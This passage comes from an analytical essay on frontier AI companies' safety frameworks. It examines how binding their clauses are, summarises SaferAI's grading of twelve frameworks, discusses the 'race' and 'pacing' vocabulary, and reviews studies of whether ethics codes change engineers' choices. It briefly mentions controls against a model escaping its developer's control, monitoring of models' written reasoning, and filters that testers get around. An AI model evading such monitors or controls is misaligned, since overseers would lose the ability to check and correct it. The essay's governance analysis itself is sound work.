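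Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Its 2025 policy said that, if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The 2026 policy instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

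OpenAI may relax its strict starting rule if a rival is careless. Anthropic's starting plan is more modest, and the company intends to tighten it if its rivals are careful. Staff at both companies must therefore judge how other developers protect their models, often without access to those developers' internal information.

### Trying the method on other clauses

Anyone can repeat this exercise by choosing a person and an action, then checking whether the wording requires that person to act or only mentions the action as a possibility. The next step is to identify who could stop the person from doing otherwise, which words need interpreting, and who interprets them. The last step is to look for exceptions elsewhere in the document.

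Under OpenAI's framework, the company is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is effectively a demand on a research manager, whose project the chief executive could shut down, but it is closer to a request to the chief executive, because only the board could enforce it and the board is free not to. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not yet implemented them, and OpenAI writes the specification. Another rule partly closes this loophole by requiring adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, but the chief executive has the final say on whether those safeguards are adequate and may accept whatever risk remains.

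Anthropic's current RSP sometimes requires the chief executive to get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on a report and on any plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the trust. But if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose unavoidable risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

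Approval is necessary only if the argument about rivals plays a "major role". The clause doesn't specify who decides whether it does, but the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. An officer who thought the argument was minor could therefore keep the decision between two people. The trust would still receive the report afterwards, and since April 2026 Anthropic has given it the power to request an outside review.

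Google DeepMind's framework has a much weaker clause on security, which Stelling and colleagues quote. It concerns models that could help a thief build even more powerful ones. The passage explains that such a theft could have long-lasting effects on society and ends, "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended." This recommendation isn't addressed to anyone and has no deadline or consequence attached. A head of security could cite it when asking for a larger budget, but an executive could refuse without breaking any rule. Stelling and colleagues still credit Google DeepMind for the passage because it links the level of security to a specific threat, which most frameworks don't do.

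In April 2026, about five weeks after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. "Allow", the weakest verb on the scale, fits this sentence. Anthropic already had that freedom, but the sentence might still give an employee who wants to propose a pause something to cite.

### Where the study goes too far

The main finding of Coggins and colleagues is that OpenAI's framework demands no evaluations. They reach it partly by arguing that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and a PDF can't make anybody do anything. By that standard, no employment contract or Act of Parliament could demand anything either, since each is only text until somebody enforces it. The finding is less informative than it sounds, because this argument would apply whatever the framework said.

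The study is inconsistent about whether a document can compel anyone. It codes the "filibuster" clause as a refusal, which assumes the document has as much force as a demand would. But if a document can't force a chief executive to run a test, it also can't prevent an adviser from blocking a launch. The chief executive's authority over the company stops the adviser, and the document only describes that authority.

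A more useful definition would count a clause as a demand when someone other than the person it binds can enforce it. OpenAI's testing rules would then be demands on its staff but requests to its chief executive. This definition keeps the study's most important point, that discretion is concentrated at the top, and doesn't depend on the file format.

It would also let the coding change with the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Companies have started to address legal requirements in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also deals with legal requirements outside the RSP. The wording that a regulator can enforce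 may therefore not be in the document that outsiders usually study.

Coggins and colleagues also leave some of the firmest language out of their tables, such as the instruction to halt development and the rule that High models "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Including these clauses wouldn't have overturned their conclusion, because the chief executive decides whether a safeguard is sufficient. But somebody who read only the tables would think OpenAI's framework is less strict than it is.

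Their choice of verbs is sometimes uncertain too. In the main findings, the clause about rivals "allows" OpenAI to release more dangerous models, but in an endnote it "encourages" more tolerance of such releases. "Allows" fits better, because OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust" its safeguards. The study doesn't report whether several people coded the clauses independently and agreed, so we can't tell how often another reader would have chosen a different verb.

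OpenAI's first framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical. Version 2 dropped low and medium because, OpenAI said, they "were not operationally involved" in its safety work. The most disputable reading comes from Coggins and colleagues, who interpret this change as encouragement to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm without extra safeguards.

But OpenAI was already releasing such models. The study mentions o1, which went on sale under the old system with a medium rating for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. The medium label never stopped a release, so removing it doesn't obviously encourage more. The phrase "Medium capabilities for severe harm" is also easy to misread as meaning that these models could already help kill thousands of people. OpenAI maintained in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't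 yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. That is the company's own judgement, but the study offers no evidence against it in those two areas.

The deletion may have had a different drawback. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous a model was on a scale from harmless to critical. With only two levels left, a model that has almost reached High gets no rating, just like one that is nowhere near it. The commentary accepts that everyone had agreed medium-risk models could be released, and that almost any good model would by then have been rated medium. On this view, the change gave readers less information without affecting the company's options.

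Sympathetic readers also find the frameworks ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another independent reading of version 2, lists the safeguards that each threshold triggers. For a model with High hacking ability, the list includes safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale use inside OpenAI, followed by the word "probably". If a careful outsider can't be sure whether a safeguard is required, employees may not be sure either, and someone senior will have to tell them.

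### Grading twelve frameworks

Coggins and colleagues examined only one OpenAI document, so we can't tell from their study whether OpenAI is unusual. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, compared twelve frameworks. They graded each on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Each criterion has a score from 0%, for a subject the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment. A score of 50% means decent information with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it, reducing it, and governing the process.

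Scores were low across the industry. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
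| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest in governance, where good provisions exist but most companies haven't copied them. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

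Analysis and evaluation is the weakest group, and even its best provisions are poor. No company reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't give the probability of such harm that it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether one chance in a hundred would be too high. No company scored above 10% for stating how well its safeguards have to work, for instance by setting a maximum success rate for people who try to get around a filter. With such a limit, the hypothetical developer of Heron would not have needed a meeting to decide whether a filter that testers beat in an afternoon was good enough.

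Scores were also very low in two other areas. Nearly every company scored zero for looking for dangers that aren't already on its list. The median score for measures against a model that escapes its developer's control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

These percentages reflect which provisions a framework contains, not how good those provisions are or how safe the company is. A company could score well for a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever trigger it. Stelling and colleagues chose the weights themselves and describe their standard as an aspiration for a young field. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The graders disclose this, and they publish their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can challenge them.

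The scores are also dated. The highest went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI is rewriting the framework that came second. Google DeepMind lost marks for having only one threshold for most risks, while OpenAI has two. In an April 2026 update to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added a new type of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains, which might address part of the criticism.

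### Discretion on paper and in practice

The two studies used different methods, but both found that the frameworks leave the important decisions to the companies' judgement. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" attached to major steps, including pauses in development, and often couldn't tell who had the final decision. The highest score for a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short was 50%, which four companies received. Close reading is good at identifying who may overrule whom, which words have no fixed meaning, and which promises a company can back out of, and other people can check the findings against the text.

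You can't tell from a framework's wording how people use the discretion it leaves them, so a company with loose wording may be more careful in practice than one with firm wording. In the SaferAI grading, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, largely because Google DeepMind's wording was more discretionary. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

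OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which on the affordance scale allows the group a role but does not require one. Yet in the same post, OpenAI reports that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

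OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. Outsiders get only what the company publishes about its major releases, so a researcher would need the group's records to learn how often the chief executive overrules it.

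## Does the wording narrow the options people consider?

The language around a rule can make an action hard to suggest even when the rule allows it. Suppose a manager at Heron's developer opens a meeting by asking how soon the company can release Heron. Attendees will probably talk about dates and filters. They are allowed to ask whether the company should release Heron at all, but anyone who does will have to change the subject first.

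Discourse analysts study how language sets up a discussion, including what a text presupposes, meaning what readers have to accept before they can disagree with it. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the presupposition still holds. "Heron's developer has stopped cutting corners" and "Heron's developer hasn't stopped cutting corners" are opposites, but both presuppose that the developer used to cut corners.

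Analysts also look at who a text presents as acting. "Capabilities advanced faster than expected" doesn't mention the people who advanced them, so readers may not consider that those people could have gone slower. Missing alternatives are harder to find because every text leaves out almost everything, so analysts usually compare the text with another on the same subject.

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark applied a version of this method to prominent statements of values for ethical AI. They found that the statements presented AI as more or less inevitable and steering it as a job for experts. The statements covered how to design AI systems well, but rarely whether to build them. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark argued that the statements used some critics' language within this narrower view.

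The method identifies the options a text leaves out, but to find out whether readers then stop considering those options, we need evidence about the readers.

### "Responsible scaling"

Scaling means building more powerful models with more computing power and data. When METR and Anthropic introduced the term "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, some people who worried about AI risk objected to the name. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, thought it falsely implied that the speed of scaling matters most for acting responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that developers should keep scaling by default.

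His second point passes the negation test, because a critic who calls a company's responsible scaling policy inadequate still seems to grant that an adequate one could exist.

Other critics wanted the default to be that each developer stays at its current level unless it can show a need to go further. One of them compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard whose options for treating a risk include deciding not to start or continue the activity that causes it. An engineer trained on that standard would have a routine way to propose not building a model, while one with only an RSP would first need a worrying test result.

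Defenders replied that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were already conditional pauses. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a useful pause needs conditions for both starting and ending, and that RSPs can supply them. Anthropic's first policy gives this argument some support, because it committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. "Conditional pause commitments", suggested as a better name, would have fitted the same rules.

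The name "Responsible Scaling Policy" probably mattered less than its critics feared. Anthropic's policy had the same name before and after the company dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind never put "scaling" in the names of their frameworks, but both also treat further development as the default. That default more likely comes from the companies' purpose than from the name. The name may still have misled outsiders about how much the policies could restrict the companies, but that is a separate effect from narrowing the options developers consider.

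### "Race"

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a race to develop AI from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that the talk could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. Governments and companies that believe they are in a race may feel less secure, talk to each other less and cut corners on safety. Stopping to consult the public starts to look like falling behind. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested instead describing AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

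The word had this effect on the public debate in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Both responses treated slowing down as giving another country an advantage, which leaves little room for countries to slow down for their own safety.

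People can also describe a race in order to argue for ending it. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They concluded that the world needs tools for slowing down together. Talk of a race can therefore make a treaty easier to propose, even though it makes it harder to propose restraint by one company.

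Anthropic's phrase "Race to the Top" still presents AI development as a competition but changes its goal. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to copy them. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He acknowledged that leading by example works best for the company that is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi replied that Anthropic is therefore running both races and encouraging others to do the same. An employee who accepts the phrase has an argument for better safeguards, but also a reason to oppose any safeguard that would make the company lose its lead.

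Experiments can test whether labels like these change what people do. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Some students heard it called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, with identical rules and payoffs. About a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. Students with a reputation for being cooperative were not clearly more likely to cooperate.

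Two words had a large effect, but the students had little except the name to help them predict the other player's behavior, while an AI executive knows a good deal about rivals' products, revenue and past conduct. A closer test would be to give AI staff the same release decision, describing it to half of them as a race and to the other half as a shared safety problem.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that by 2018 companies really were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Talk of an AI race and the competition itself grew together, so we can't tell which came first.

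### "Pacing" in the employees' letter

The signatories of the July 2026 letter asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists signatories including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

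The letter warns of a danger that "capability development rapidly accelerates", without saying who is accelerating it. It describes the companies as organisations under pressure and addresses its only request to a government. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, partly filled this gap in a comment beside his signature, where he wanted the companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government. The wording also has an innocent explanation, since employees can't make promises for their employers and they were arguing that no company can solve the problem alone.

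The word "pacing" may have widened support for the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the organisers for separating it from older terms such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and for asking only for preparation. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could therefore sign the same text. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

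We can't tell how much the new word helped the 2026 letter win support from the leaders of AI companies. A well-known open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and didn't get this kind of support from them. But the 2026 letter also asked for less, and its signatories had seen three more years of progress. Organisers could test the effect of the wording next time by showing comparable groups of employees the same request with "pace", "slow" or "pause" in it and counting the signatures.

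Many people may accept the same word because each takes it to mean something different. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development, which is more than they had written. After Amodei's first essay, Elon Musk described a weaker measure. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company could endorse "pacing" in his sense without delaying the training of its next model.

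### Amodei's two essays

Amodei used more demanding wording in the September essay. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", making clear who has to act. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Earlier calls for a pause had made little sense to him because the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. He compared studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He described Anthropic's approach as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. A reader who accepts those as the two extremes will find the middle attractive, but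 developers have other options. They could, for example, stop at the present level for some years and keep selling the models they have.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A reader who accepts that description would not consider a pause an option. Yet in the same sentence he promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Stopping must therefore be feasible for Anthropic, so "infeasible" presumably refers to a halt by everyone.

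The promise to stop differs from an if-then commitment because it depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, and Amodei didn't name a test result that would oblige them to do so. He gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. thezvi pointed out that the first reason seems to depend on China not pausing too, and wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone who mattered. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether Amodei thinks a worldwide pause would be wrong or merely unlikely.

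The second essay also proposed laws, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means roughly "I really hope Google crushes them", developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, though they could use it for safety work in the meantime. If each new model helped to design the next, a 60-day wait would allow about six steps a year and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the models worked. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26.

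This gives "pacing" a meaning that someone could check. A company can follow the rule without stopping training or sales, a kind of option that hardly existed when the choice was between scaling and pausing.

### OpenAI's limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him.

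OpenAI said plainly that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that took away humanity's control of its future. But it also considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it described the great question for society as how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Anyone who answers that question, even with "only slightly", has accepted that somebody will build it. The word "remain" in the title also implies that people are in control now.

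Pachocki had proposed a way to measure such limits on 22 November. He suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log P(token, given the tokens before it)

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for models with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

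Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a level they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, perhaps with a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, but it would bind every developer to the same limit. Stopping there would then be a normal stage of development, and nobody would have to argue for it during a launch.

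Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The choice of measure would also affect what counts as progress. In Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. A limit based on perplexity alone might have allowed much of the progress made in those years. Pachocki does want to use other measurements alongside perplexity.

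### Google DeepMind and the options left out

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times, "Being at the frontier is priority zero" (reported in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He credited AI's growing ability to improve AI with speeding up Google's progress, whereas Amodei had given the same development as a reason to slow down. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would keep oversight of the process because of the risk of losing control, and in his account this oversight makes it acceptable to go faster. Neither Mathur nor Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports him discussing a slower pace.

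| Text or speaker | What becomes easier to propose | What is ruled out or left out |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Preparing tools to slow the whole frontier later | Leaves out slowing down now, or by one company alone |
| Amodei, September | Slower progress, to give safety work a year or two more | Rules out halting training |
| Amodei, November | Legal speed limits on AI that improves AI; stopping if safe AI proves impossible | Rules out stopping or pausing AI development now |
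| Pachocki, November | A shared line that developers won't cross until monitoring improves | Leaves out where the line is and what a company should do if rivals refuse |
| OpenAI, November | Caps on superintelligence; never building it if people would lose control | Rules out an end to building smarter AI now |
| Kavukcuoglu, November | Faster development with human oversight | Leaves out slower development |

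All six concern how fast companies should develop AI and under what controls. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of existential threats draws attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. Pacing research carefully does not prevent a company from selling the results to an army.

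Even the meaning of "frontier" is disputed. Amodei says his proposed rules target frontier companies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI official, replied that model legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists covers any model trained with 10^25 computing operations. InfoQ reports that he put today's frontier at about 10^27, a hundred times more. If Sacks has described the draft correctly, small companies that adapt existing models could be subject to rules that most readers of the essay would expect to apply only to the largest companies.

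At least some people inside the companies can still imagine the missing options. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, called publicly for a pause when he resigned in September, although the company preferred to speak of responsible scaling and a race to the top. His case is weaker evidence of what he could have proposed in a meeting and expected colleagues to take seriously.

### Did the words or the conduct come first?

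A new word could have caused a change in a company's conduct only if the company adopted the word before the change.

OpenAI was discussing slowing down well before the employees' letter. Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that in November 2025 the company suggested safety research should inform decisions such as whether to slow AI development while people studied systems that can improve themselves. Altman began talking about pacing in public in the week of the letter. In September he said it had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI was already using the word "pacing" when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that same month.

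However, the Hugging Face break-in came before both the new vocabulary and the pause, and could have caused each independently. The letter's organisers may have chosen "pacing" before they knew about the break-in, since OpenAI disclosed it only about a week earlier and a thousand signatures take time to collect. The letter is dated only "July 2026", so we can't tell from the text which came first.

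OpenAI had used the language of control earlier, but with a different meaning. In August, Altman said in an interview that people should "deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). He was worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI. By November, OpenAI was using almost the same words to argue for limits on the AI itself. Searching for the first use of a phrase can therefore give the wrong date for the idea.

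At Anthropic, Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, and in November he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. InfoQ also reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety work over the preceding months and had recently held back some releases. Without dates for those decisions, we can't say whether they followed the essay or Amodei was describing a change already under way.

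Google DeepMind's case is harder still because its chief executive changed. Demis Hassabis held the job in July, when he called for an international body to set standards for new models. Kavukcuoglu replaced him in August, before Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's plan in September. The company's tone may have differed between July and November only because different people were speaking for it.

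## Do written codes and policies change what individual engineers do?

A safety framework affects a product only if somebody acts on it, for example by building a filter, running a test or objecting to a launch date. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing how developers at a frontier company work with and without such a framework. The closest test used an older document, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing. The ACM intends its code to guide members' decisions.

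### The ACM experiment

For *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

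Everyone then read 11 vignettes (short descriptions of a dilemma) and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven vignettes came from questions that programmers had asked on an online forum about issues such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students. Because people don't need a code to answer easy questions, the researchers favoured dilemmas on which people in a pilot study had disagreed.

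McNamara and colleagues compared the answers of participants who saw the code with those of participants who didn't, and found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. The result held when they excluded two students who had barely looked at the code. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't.

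"We were unable to find any effect," Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service. This is more careful than saying the code has no effect, because the study could easily have missed a modest one. Suppose half the professionals would choose an action without the code, and the code changes that share by ten percentage points. With groups of 49 and 56, a standard test would detect the change only about one time in six. The share would have to change by about 27 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers also corrected for running many tests, which made effects even harder to detect.

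The comparison group had also just read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. The code might have a larger effect compared with no mention of ethics at all. Participants also reported what they would do, without a deadline, a manager or any penalty for ignoring the code. In a real company, those pressures could make a code matter more or less.

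A safety framework differs from the ACM code in ways that might matter. The code gives general principles to a whole profession, while a framework specifies particular tests and which executive decides on the results. An engineer at the developer of the hypothetical model Heron would also deal with the framework repeatedly over months. The experiment is good evidence that reading a document once has little effect, but weaker evidence about a rule that is part of someone's job.

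The study also found a stronger pattern, unrelated to the code. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and only one professional mentioned the scandal, so we can't check the pattern among professionals. Still, the pattern suggests that a vivid incident could influence engineers more than written principles, which is another reason to be careful about crediting frameworks for caution that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

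### Replications and later tests

The ACM experiment was a variation on a 1998 study by Cleek and Leonard, who found no significant effect of corporate codes on business students. The literature review by McNamara and colleagues shows mixed results in other fields, listing six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. Later papers often cite the ACM experiment as settling whether codes affect decisions, though these citations are not replications. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, cites the experiment's result and adds that several other studies support the idea that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions.

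*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) reported a more encouraging result from five student projects that were required to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method from business ethics for working through a dilemma. The students paid more attention to ethics and took more responsibility for it, even when they had little enthusiasm for the method. Five projects can't establish much, and paying more attention to ethics doesn't necessarily change decisions. Still, these students had to work through a procedure, whereas the participants in the ACM experiment only had to read something.

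### When codes and pledges have an effect

Research on corporate codes suggests that their effect depends largely on enforcement. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined the results of more than a hundred studies of unethical choices at work. Once they accounted for other features of the organisation, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Most of this evidence is correlational, and companies that enforce their codes probably also hire and promote differently, which may explain part of the association.

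Leadership seems to matter too. Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Formal features such as a written code or a telephone hotline mattered less than whether leaders took ethics seriously, rewarded it and acted in line with the policy. Results were worse where employees thought the programme existed to protect senior management from blame. Staff at an AI company could see a framework the same way if executives mentioned it only in press statements.

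Honesty pledges also put a written standard in front of people, and for a time researchers thought they had found an easy way to make pledges work. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people lied less on a form if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Their evidence included records from a car insurer whose customers had to state how far they had driven. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

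In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues published five variations on the experiment, with 4,559 participants, and a close repetition with 1,235. None showed that signing first made people more honest. The next year, other researchers showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Pledges may still work, since these failures concern only where people sign. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who could earn more real money in a game by evading tax. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. The wording mattered, and even experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best.

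The participants in that study made their promise just before they had a chance to cheat, whereas an engineer may have read the company's framework in her first week and not opened it since. A company could shorten that gap by requiring a named engineer to confirm, on the release form for Heron, which threshold the model has reached and which safeguard is running. Managers could also enforce that requirement. Nobody has tested whether this would work at an AI company, but it is more like the successful interventions than publishing a framework online is.

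### What engineers say about their own work

Interviews can explain why engineers ignore a policy even when they agree with it. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said this work depended on individual volunteers and often began only after bad publicity or outside pressure. It was unclear who was accountable for the results, and employees' performance metrics didn't reward the work. Interviewees wanted their organisations to make it part of ordinary processes, with clear responsibilities and support from senior leaders.

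For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to promote AI ethics in technology companies. They found the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts. Product launches took priority over ethics, and ethical results were hard to express in the numbers the companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these employees relied on to get their work done.

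Without much support from the organisation, employees took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem. Somebody who delayed a launch could become known as difficult, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. A framework could reduce this risk by making objections less personal, since an employee could say "the rule requires another test" instead of "I don't think this is safe". But if managers treat the rule as a formality, citing it may not protect the employee.

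Other engineers don't see the problem as theirs. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Modern software consists of modules that different people build and combine, and many interviewees thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their control, ability or responsibility. The person who built a component couldn't know how customers would use it, and whoever used it hadn't been the one to build it.

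That attitude may be quite common at a frontier developer, where one team trains the model, another filters its answers and a third sells access. A framework that assigns each safeguard to somebody, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's partly do, may encourage everyone else to leave safety to the people named. An earlier study by Harrington, described by McNamara and colleagues, gives some reason to worry about this. In that study, codes did little to prevent employees from misusing computers, and a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

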